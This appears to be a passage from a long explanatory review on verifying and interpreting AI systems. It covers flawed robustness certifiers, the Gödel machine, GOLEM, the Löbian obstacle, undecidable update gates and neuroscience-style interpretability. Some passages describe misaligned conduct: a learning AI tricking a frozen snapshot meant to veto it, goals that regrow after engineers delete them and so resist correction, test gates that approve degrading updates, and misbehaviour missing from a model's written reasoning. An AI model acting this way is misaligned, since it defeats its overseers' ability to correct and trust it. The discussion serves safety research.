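Digital neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 largely avoid this problem. Self-assembling networks of tiny wires are at the other extreme. They form when somebody casts a drop of liquid containing the wires onto a surface, and each device ends up with a unique arrangement, as Rager and Webster point out in a LessWrong post on the safety of such hardware. The devices therefore share no common design to prove anything about, and engineers would have to map and verify each one separately.

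### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a certifier that other researchers had published. The certifier computes in advance a limit L on how fast the gap between two of a network's scores can change as the input changes. An input change of size ε cannot alter the network's answer if that answer's score leads every other score by more than ε × L.

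If the robot's detector gives "person" a score of 7 and "trolley" 4, and L is 2, no change smaller than 1.5 can reverse the answer. But if the certifier mistakenly calculates L as 0.02, it will vouch for changes of up to 150. (Spiking units don't suit this method, because near the threshold an arbitrarily small change in input can produce a spike, so there is no such limit.)

Tobler and colleagues produced an error of this kind on purpose. They trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network about as sensitive as before. Because of a bug, the certifier calculated limits that were far too small. It certified the network as correct and robust on 98.42 percent of 10,000 test images. For 8,682 of these certified images, the researchers found a permitted change that altered the network's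 answer. Somebody could use the same trick to publish a fragile network that appears certified.

They found two more faults. The certifier approved any output in which all the scores were equal, even though the slightest change could then make one score the highest. Rounding errors could also make it calculate a limit of zero.

Their replacement is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check code against a specification. It uses exact fractions where the old program rounded, and a computer has checked the proof that its certificates are correct. It handles only networks of fully connected ReLU layers, and some problems with rounding remain.

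Few of the tools in the annual contest come with such a proof. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample in the main track. The winner had one such error, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The true number of errors may be higher. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false claim that a property holds is caught only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers, and in the longer term they want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

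## Do guarantees survive when a system learns or rewrites itself?

Even a correct proof covers only the version of the system that was checked. Suppose each update independently has a 0.999 probability of preserving a safety property. The probability that the property survives 1,000 updates is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. To raise that to 99 percent, engineers would have to cut the risk per update from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. A later update might restore a lost property, but the system would have been running without it in the meantime.

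### Learners that are never finished

Byrnes thinks brain-like AI can't avoid this problem, because brains never stop learning. The developers of a language model train it and fix its weights before release, which gives them a finished object to examine. If the model meets two claims that seem to conflict during training, such as that demand curves slope down and that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages, the conflict can change its weights. After release, the model can only work out an answer in its temporary activity. A brain-like machine uses the same algorithm before and after release and keeps what it learns, so there is never a final version to certify. At Byrnes's guess of five edits a second, if each edit had a one in 100,000 chance of breaking the property, the property would have a 24 percent chance of surviving an eight-hour shift.

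Language-model agents can also change after release, for example by saving notes for later sessions. But notes are inputs, so a proof that covered every input to the fixed weights would still hold. If the weights themselves change, a proof about the old weights doesn't automatically apply to the new ones.

Byrnes compares an AI that keeps learning to a new president who wants to stay honest. She can give an accountant the passwords to her bank accounts and ask him to report anything suspicious, and she can meet regularly with a sensible friend. These measures help a little, but she has no fully reliable way to control what she will want later. Likewise, an AI that sincerely tries to be helpful today might stop trying after six months of new ideas and experiences. Byrnes still expects capable AI to need continual learning, or something equally troublesome.

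He suggests that developers could keep a snapshot of the AI and let it veto some of what the later version does. The snapshot never changes, so engineers would have to check it only once. Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea, but he points out that the later version might trick the snapshot, or that the snapshot might obstruct a later version that has changed for the better.

The second problem could arise without any deception. Suppose that by June the hospital robot has learned that patients on a certain sedative tend to step sideways without warning, so it takes a longer route around their ward. The January snapshot has no information about the sedative, so it predicts a late parcel with no benefit and vetoes the route. The engineers could give the snapshot June's world model, but its judgements would then depend on a model they hadn't checked.

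### The Gödel machine

An explicit goal-directed system could require a proof that a change to itself is good before making it. The Gödel machine, a design in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), works this way. It starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the proof searcher), what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function.

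The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, each alongside a candidate rewrite of the machine's software. The programs can add only axioms and valid deductions from earlier lines to a proof. When the searcher finds a proof that running the rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the software as it is, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the searcher.

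If the machine leaves its software unchanged, it keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would raise its expected utility from 100 to 110, but further searching would probably find a better one and raise it to 120. The machine can't prove that making the first rewrite is better than continuing to search, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine does make is the best available, given its axioms, resources and initial search method.

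The machine evaluates each rewrite using its current utility function. A rewrite that made the hospital robot indifferent to damaged parcels would have to score well under a function that assigns −20 to damage. This protects the robot's goal, including any mistakes in it, for the reason Omohundro gave.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a general definition of improvement, any machine that demands proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. The axioms can also be false. Sotala and Yampolskiy point to cryptography, where attackers have broken protocols despite correct security proofs, because the proofs assumed things that weren't true of the protocols in use.

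### GOLEM

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers the Gödel machine infeasible. His alternative, GOLEM, keeps the idea of checking every change against the original goal but replaces the proof with an estimate. A forerunner appears in Goertzel's *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), a blog post named after a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a strict parent who keeps reminding it of its goals. The design has these main parts:

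- The goal evaluator, which sits outside the rest of the system, rates how well each possible future would fulfil the goal.
- The searcher looks for new programs.
- The predictor estimates how likely a given program is to lead to a given future.
- The tester, which never changes, checks how well a predictor would have done on the system's stored history.
- The metaprogram, also fixed, installs the program with the highest expected goal achievement, and looks for better searchers and predictors in the same way.

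Suppose the hospital robot's searcher finds a program that delivers parcels faster but breaks more of them. The predictor estimates how often each result would occur, and the evaluator rates the results by the original goal. If the breakages outweigh the extra speed, the metaprogram keeps the old program.

Goertzel makes preserving this architecture part of the system's goal. He conjectured that one could then prove the system would keep it, provided the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He did not finish a proof, and his *GOLEM* (2014) offers an "informal but careful argument" instead. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the paper as concluding that GOLEM either pursues its original goals or stops acting altogether.

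The predictor is a weak point because the tester can check it only against the past, which is a poor guide to what a radically new program would do. Goertzel thinks the evaluator is the harder problem. As the world changes, somebody has to update the goal while keeping to its spirit. If the evaluator had the same design as GOLEM, it would need its own evaluator, and the series would have to end with something people trust for other reasons.

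Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* (2026) adds that a system can also drift from its goals through changes nobody chose, such as forgetting and corrupted data. He proposes repair rules that rebuild a damaged goal from the memories and habits connected with it, as he thinks human minds do. Suppose each round of changes and damage moves a system 2 units away from its goal. If repair then halves the distance, the distance after each repair settles at 2 units. If repair removes only 1 unit, the distance grows by 1 unit every round without limit, although no single round looks alarming.

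Goertzel had worked out the theory by July 2026 but had not yet run the experiments. If the method works, correcting the system will be harder, because a goal that recovers from accidental damage may also return after an engineer deletes it on purpose.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that relies on proofs has a problem handing over to a successor. Suppose the hospital robot acts only after proving that an action is safe, and its successor would follow the same rule with the same axioms. The robot can't work out everything the successor will do, so it must prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Because they share the same axioms, the robot would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

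Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem as follows. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X.

If the robot could prove "if I can prove that pushing through the crowd is safe, then it is safe", it could prove that pushing through is safe without knowing anything about the crowd. The same reasoning applies to any statement, including "0 = 1". A robot that could prove that everything it proves is true could therefore prove anything, and its proofs would be worthless. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

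The robot can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose the axioms come in levels, and each level adds the assumption that proofs at the level below are reliable. A robot at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8, but after ten handovers the robot is at level 0 and can't approve a successor.

Logicians have found partial ways around this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two earlier constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, while every agent keeps at least a set level of deductive power. The paper itself proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same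 obstacle arises in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, and offers two replacements that avoid it.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to stop requiring certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility will keep some of its properties even when it could change them.

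Those conditions require the agent to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no real machine does. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax this requirement, and finds that errors in the agent's knowledge of its own future choices weaken the guarantee by the same amount. If the hospital robot can misjudge the value of those choices by up to 0.5, it may prefer a self-modification that is as much as 0.5 worse than leaving itself unchanged. The guarantee becomes exact only if learning shrinks this error towards zero.

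*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the proof-based approach because AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. It also argues that an agent's proofs about its surroundings rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This criticism is fair for proofs about the outside world but applies less to proofs about the agent's own code. Language models and brain-like learners avoid the Löbian obstacle because they don't choose actions by proof, so they also have no proof to pass on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats trusting a successor and trusting a self that keeps learning as versions of one problem, so both design families face it in some form.

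### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They call a system aligned if a given judge function approves its output for every input, and conclude that no method can determine, for every system, whether it is aligned.

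The hospital robot example shows why. For any program M, an engineer could write a controller that keeps the robot parked while running M, then drives it into a wall if M ever stops. That controller is safe only if M runs forever. A method for checking the safety of every controller could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

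Moser and colleagues apply similar reasoning to systems that improve themselves. In many current projects, an AI agent proposes a change to its own code or instructions, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or an AI reviewer, decides whether to accept it. Moser and colleagues construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always reaches a decision must therefore accept some bad updates or reject some good ones.

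A gate that decides partly at random faces the same limit, even if it has to be right only two-thirds of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome update harder to find but doesn't remove it. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a human.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety property will still hold after the system next modifies itself.

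These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but an engineer needs a proof about only one program and can choose one that is easy to prove things about. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with parts that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They note that ordinary feed-forward networks always stop, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. A filter can then pass each output to the judge function and replace any rejected output with one the judge accepts. The guarantee holds for any network that stops, even after retraining.

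However, somebody has to write the judge, and an acceptable replacement action must always be available. Stopping, for example, is not acceptable if the hospital robot is blocking a doorway.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that such checks certify only one version of a system, and that a general AI may change itself into a different one. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and such a system is no longer general. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem. A robot that learns a new greeting every day never stops changing, but if its greetings can't affect its motors, a single proof about its speed remains valid. The difficulty arises when a machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the parts that keep it safe.

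Rice's theorem favours neither design family, since a brain emulation and a planner are both programs. Either kind can be guaranteed to stop, for example by running a spiking network for a fixed number of steps or giving a planner a time limit. Explicit designs have a practical advantage because their parts are separate, so engineers can lock one while another learns. In the brain-like machine Byrnes describes, engineers could lock the reward rules, but those rules only influence what the machine learns and don't block dangerous actions. Engineers could still put a filter around the machine, as with any other.

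### Learning within limits

Some researchers restrict how a system may learn so that a property holds after every update. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe work by Spears, who combined machine learning with formal verification and looked for "safe" learning operators, which are kinds of change that always keep a system within its constraints.

The two-jug puzzle shows how such an operator could work. Suppose a model checker has proved that the agent never reaches some forbidden state, and learning can only delete moves from the agent's list. Every remaining path was already in the map the checker searched, so the proof is certain to hold after 1,000 updates without another check. Learning that adds moves has no such guarantee, because a new move might open a path to the forbidden state. Deleting moves can still break a guarantee that the agent will reach its target, as happened when the engineer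 barred the jug agent from returning to earlier states.

Shielding lets the system learn freely but uses a verified supervisor to block any action that could violate the guaranteed property. Proof-carrying code requires each update to come with a proof that a simple program can check. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods as permanent compromises that each give up some freedom to change, some speed or some exactness in the guarantee.

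For many machines this is a reasonable compromise. Engineers could let the hospital robot learn to brake further from people than its proven 4.5 metres, but never closer, and the original proof about people at walking speed would still hold. Similarly, the cockpit agent learned a pilot's preferences, but this learning could not affect its alerts about dangerous errors.

If the robot retrains its person detector, though, the proof's assumption that detection is accurate may become false, even if the braking rule stays the same. The engineers could freeze the detector too, but then it couldn't learn to recognise a patient in an unfamiliar wheelchair.

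When nobody can write down the property to be guaranteed, developers usually rely on tests. Moser and colleagues show that if each test has a time limit and the number of proposed updates is limited, a gate can test every update and reliably find one that raises the score. But repeatedly raising the score can make the system worse.

In a small version of their example, an agent can do ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can do has fallen from ten to five. The gate approves every update, without any deception by the system. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a longer limit. With a limit long enough for the slow answers, a retest after the first update would show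 that the agent could do only nine tasks.

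## Does seeing every connection let us explain and predict behaviour?

Tests can miss a fault, and proofs cover only what somebody has specified, so an engineer may want to look inside a machine and work out what it is doing. Neuroscientists have long tried to do this with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a machine that engineers already understood completely.

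### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (the switches it computes with) and written a simulator that calculates the state of every one. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as one of the chip's behaviours.

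They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn one. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a circuit that does arithmetic. The researchers wanted to see whether standard analysis of the data would lead to this description.

First they removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain injuries. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit that any program can use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

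A small adding circuit shows how the mistake arises. Suppose one game computes 1 + 2, which in binary is 01 + 10 = 11, and another computes 1 + 1, which is 01 + 01 = 10. Only the second sum carries a digit. If we remove the part of the circuit that carries, the first game still works, but the second gets 00 instead of 10. The part looks specific to the second game, but removing it would affect any program that has to carry a digit.

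The other methods also found real patterns without leading to an explanation:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort the transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The examples examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
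| Test whether one region's past activity helps forecast another's | Some correct links, such as from the registers to the accumulator | The accumulator also affects the registers, a link that the method missed in Pitfall |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

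Yet the simulator reproduced the chip's behaviour perfectly. A complete wiring map and exact knowledge of what a transistor does were enough to predict what the chip would do by running a copy of it, but not enough for these methods to explain its behaviour.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. They point out that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating one sum instead of doing everything a game requires. They also think that a researcher who guessed the right structure could test the guess fairly easily. Researchers who study artificial networks have had some success by guessing and testing in this way.

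### A plan inside a trained network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. It had no separate world model, and nobody had programmed it to search. But it solved more levels when given extra time before its first move, as a planner would. Since a large set of learned habits might produce the same behaviour, the researchers looked for a plan inside the network.

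The researchers guessed that, for each square, the network would store the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never.

Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. The researchers trained probes to read these numbers. A probe scores each of five possible answers by multiplying the 32 numbers by a set of weights for that answer and adding up the results, then picks the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 more, using what the agent went on to do as the correct answers. Probes that read the network's numbers did far better than probes that read the board. The network had therefore computed information about the agent's future moves that a simple formula couldn't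 get from the board.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed paths from boxes to targets, though often with a gap. The network appeared to extend several paths at a time, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it started on an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy.

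A probe can read information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the plan. To make the network represent "never" at a square, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the numbers stored there. Suppose a square has only two numbers, (1, 0.2), and the weights are (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "never". "Left" scores 1 and "never" scores 0.4, so the probe's answer is "left". Adding (0, 2) changes the numbers to (1, 2.2). "Never" then scores 4.4 and "left" still scores 1, so the answer becomes "never".

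The researchers tried this in specially designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short route. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the first step towards the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made random changes of a similar size:

| What the researchers tried to change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
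| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random changes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random changes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore affects what the agent does. The agent's source code contains no planner, so someone who looked for one there might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan. This means a system's design family can be a poor guide to what is going on inside it.

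Sokoban made the search easier than usual because the board divides into squares, the network keeps separate numbers for each square, and the researchers knew in advance what a plan would have to contain. If a hospital robot's plan depended on a patient's mood, an inspector would discover this only if she thought to train a probe for it. Even in Sokoban, attempts to reroute a box failed about a fifth of the time in the best layer. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

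Methods from neuroscience can help with this work. In April 2026, *Deeper Learning*, a research blog from Harvard's Kempner Institute, described agents that had to find food and survive in simulated arenas. The agents remembered where food was and planned future moves, much as foraging insects and rodents do. The researchers could detect this only with analysis tools inspired by neuroscience.

### What single neurons do

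Researchers can use probes to find only the concepts they already know to look for. They could read a network more directly if each neuron had a clear function, but for years most thought that was hopeless. The best-known example of a neuron without a clear function came from an early image-recognition network, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same ones. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts first, usually by training a second network.

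In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Almost no neurons in the last layer of that network were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to its architecture and weak research tools. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He calls his essay a working hypothesis.

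A neuron's activity in a language model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of these "poles" have one main job. Researchers at Anthropic reached a compatible result by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron they describe adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about John the Evangelist. The neuron responds to two unrelated topics but adds the same output for each.

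A model's knowledge of a fact is still spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Researchers may not need a second network to trace a model's computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a computation takes about as few neurons as it takes features extracted by a second network.

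Others doubt that this makes models much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* cites two critics quoted in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks more than 99.99 percent of what goes on inside the best models is still a mystery.

The microprocessor analysis failed even though engineers knew exactly what every transistor did, which is another reason for caution. A neuron that adds "John" is more informative than a switch, but a model's behaviour depends on many neurons acting together. If a decision passes through 20 poles, each with an independent 90 percent chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

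Real computations use many more than 20. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that when one model kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token (a piece of text about the length of a word) in the parts they tested, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so an inspector would have more to read.

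Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully decompose a model into parts that people can understand, partly because safety work needs results sooner. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a new focus on catching misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and on tracing the causes of particular incidents. These goals are narrower, like the question about Sokoban, and they have become more urgent because the latest models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning.

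### A driving controller with 19 neurons

In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and co-authors tried to make a neural network readable by modelling its wiring on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The network steers a car to keep it in its lane. Signals pass from sensory inputs to 12 interneurons, then to 6 command neurons and then to one motor neuron, which sets the steering. These 19 neurons have 253 connections. The researchers presented the design as a way to make self-driving systems auditable.

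An engineer can plot the activity of all 19 neurons along a stretch of road and see which ones become active in a bend. The 19 neurons form only 171 pairs, so she could compare them all in a few days, but a layer of 4,096 neurons has more than eight million pairs.

The wiring may help too, because signals move through the groups in a known order and most of the possible connections are missing. But engineers can build small, sparse, layered networks without copying a worm's wiring. To separate the effects of size and wiring, researchers would have to train an ordinary network of the same size and a worm-like network a thousand times larger, then test how well people could predict what each would do. The published comparisons mainly measured driving performance, so they don't answer this question. Small size seems the more likely explanation, since a worm-like network with 19,000 neurons would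 be far too big to inspect in this way.

Small networks can also be useful without brain-like wiring. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026) found that researchers could greatly compress the large networks they use to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond.

The 19 neurons are also only part of the driving system. A conventional image-processing network first turns each camera picture into 32 numbers, and this network contains most of the system's roughly 75,000 adjustable values. If it mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, the engineer may see the command neurons respond correctly to that mistaken input.

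### What wiring maps leave out

The worm's own nervous system has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of its connections in 1986. If small size and a full map were enough, researchers should be able to predict how signals travel through it.

In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton tested this by activating one neuron at a time with light while recording the others in the worm's head. They covered more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to. A wiring map doesn't include these routes. The measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the map did.

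So a small network isn't automatically predictable. Engineers know exactly how the parts of the driving controller and the microprocessor behave, but biologists have to measure what each of the worm's neurons does.

Maps of the fruit fly's brain have similar gaps. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that the maps don't directly record whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, and that they leave out electrical connections. They also show the brain at a single moment, although connections change with experience.

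Whether a connection excites or inhibits can reverse a prediction, and the map doesn't show which it does. Suppose neuron A excites neurons B and C, each with a strength of 10, and C connects to B, also with a strength of 10. When A fires, B receives 10 directly. If C excites B, the total is 20 and B probably fires, but if C inhibits B, the total is 0 and B stays silent.

Modellers fill the gaps with estimates, and this can work well. In 2024 Philip Shiu and co-authors published a model of the whole fly brain. It treats each neuron as a simple leaky integrate-and-fire unit and takes the connections from the map. Machine-learning predictions of which chemical each neuron releases determine which connections excite and which inhibit. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons known to help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Silencing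 the neurons the model identified stopped living flies from extending the proboscis. This is good evidence that the model had identified part of the real circuit.

The 95 percent accuracy often quoted for this model appears to be the share of its yes-or-no predictions that matched experiments, such as whether activating a certain type of neuron makes a fly extend its proboscis. The study concentrated on feeding and grooming, so the figure can't mean that the model reproduces 95 percent of what a fly does.

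Even as a score on yes-or-no questions, 95 percent should be compared with the score from always giving the more common answer. Suppose researchers test 100 types of neuron and only 8 trigger the response. A model that always predicts no response is right 92 times. A model that correctly identifies 3 of the 8 and makes no false alarms is right 95 times, although it misses the other 5. The silencing experiments are more convincing than the percentage.

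Predictions about vision have had mixed results. A team led by Srinivas Turaga built 50 models of the fly's visual system from a wiring map and trained them to detect motion. The models' activity matched almost everything that 26 earlier studies had found in living flies. But Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from a wider range of visual cells and found that cell types with similar connections didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks such simulations give a rough picture of what a brain area does but are unreliable for individual cells.

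### The embodied fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the simulated brain, which Eon had based on the 2024 model, has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The new part was the link to a simulated body, and Eon hadn't released the code for it.

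Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the video shows very little about the brain model. The foundation promotes brain emulation research, so it does not object to the goal itself. It points out that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming. The brain model only switched them on, and the body's software could turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The environment was also very simple. Dust accumulated and the fly groomed, then a smell appeared and the fly followed it. Carboncopies suggests that a random generator, or a model of another animal's brain, could produce equally fly-like behaviour in the same set-up.

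The glowing neural activity beside the fly came from a separate model of the visual system, not from the model that controlled the fly. Researchers had trained the visual model on a task, and it doesn't represent any individual fly.

Carboncopies agrees that it is worth testing how much of an animal's behaviour its wiring can account for, and regards the demonstration as a minimal test of this. To count as an emulation, the model's neurons would have to become active in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, even when the fly isn't doing anything in particular. Researchers could start by replacing Eon's brain model with random signals. If viewers couldn't tell the difference, the fly's walk would be evidence only about the body's software.

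### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Matching a brain's internal activity is a stricter test than matching behaviour, but a model can pass it for the wrong reasons too. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building large AI models of human or mouse brains that year. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help explain the brain, even if they predict its activity well.

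One reason for doubt is that very different models can predict brain activity about equally well. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared how well image-recognition networks with different architectures predicted neural recordings from monkeys. After training, their scores barely differed, with a standard deviation of less than 0.03. The exception was V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, where networks with known biological features built in did significantly better. Resembling the brain can therefore improve a model's predictions, but a good score doesn't prove that the model is brain-like. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) adds that a score doesn't show which aspects of the brain's response a model has captured.

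A team at Harvard found that visual cortex models with similar prediction scores differed in how well they could control neurons. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, October 2026) describes how the team used each model to create images that should make a chosen neuron fire at 11 different rates, some far outside its normal range. The team then showed the images to monkeys and measured how the neuron responded.

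The team had already seen large differences in earlier versions of the experiment. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one, meaning one trained on images altered to cause errors. The two were about equally good at predicting responses to ordinary photographs. But in one monkey, the average correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.86 for the adversarially trained network's images and 0.47 for the standard network's. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) reported a wider test with ten networks and five monkeys, in which adversarially trained networks again gave the best control. Their images emphasised shapes, while those from other networks emphasised textures.

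Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a good predictor can fail at control. Suppose a neuron responds only to shape. Model A has learned this correctly, but model B also gives weight to fine texture:

A: firing = shape

B: firing = shape + 3 × texture

Suppose that in ordinary photographs, shape varies with a standard deviation of 2 and texture with a standard deviation of 0.1. Model B's errors would have a standard deviation of 0.3, and it would explain about 98 percent of the variation in firing, so few experiments would distinguish it from model A.

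Now suppose researchers use each model to find the smallest change to an image that should raise firing by 10. With model A, they increase shape by 10, and the neuron's firing rises by 10. Model B gives texture more weight than shape, so the smallest change is to increase shape by 1 and texture by 3, for a predicted rise of 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The real neuron ignores texture, so its firing rises by only 1.

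If the researchers give model B the image they made with model A, model B correctly predicts a rise of 10. In practice, the Harvard team found that some models whose own images couldn't control neurons could still predict which of the other models' images would work.

Model B fits the neuron's behaviour in ordinary conditions but doesn't share its mechanism, and the two differ greatly only when somebody searches for an extreme result. A planner that searches a learned world model for the best plan runs the same risk of finding a case where the model is wrong.

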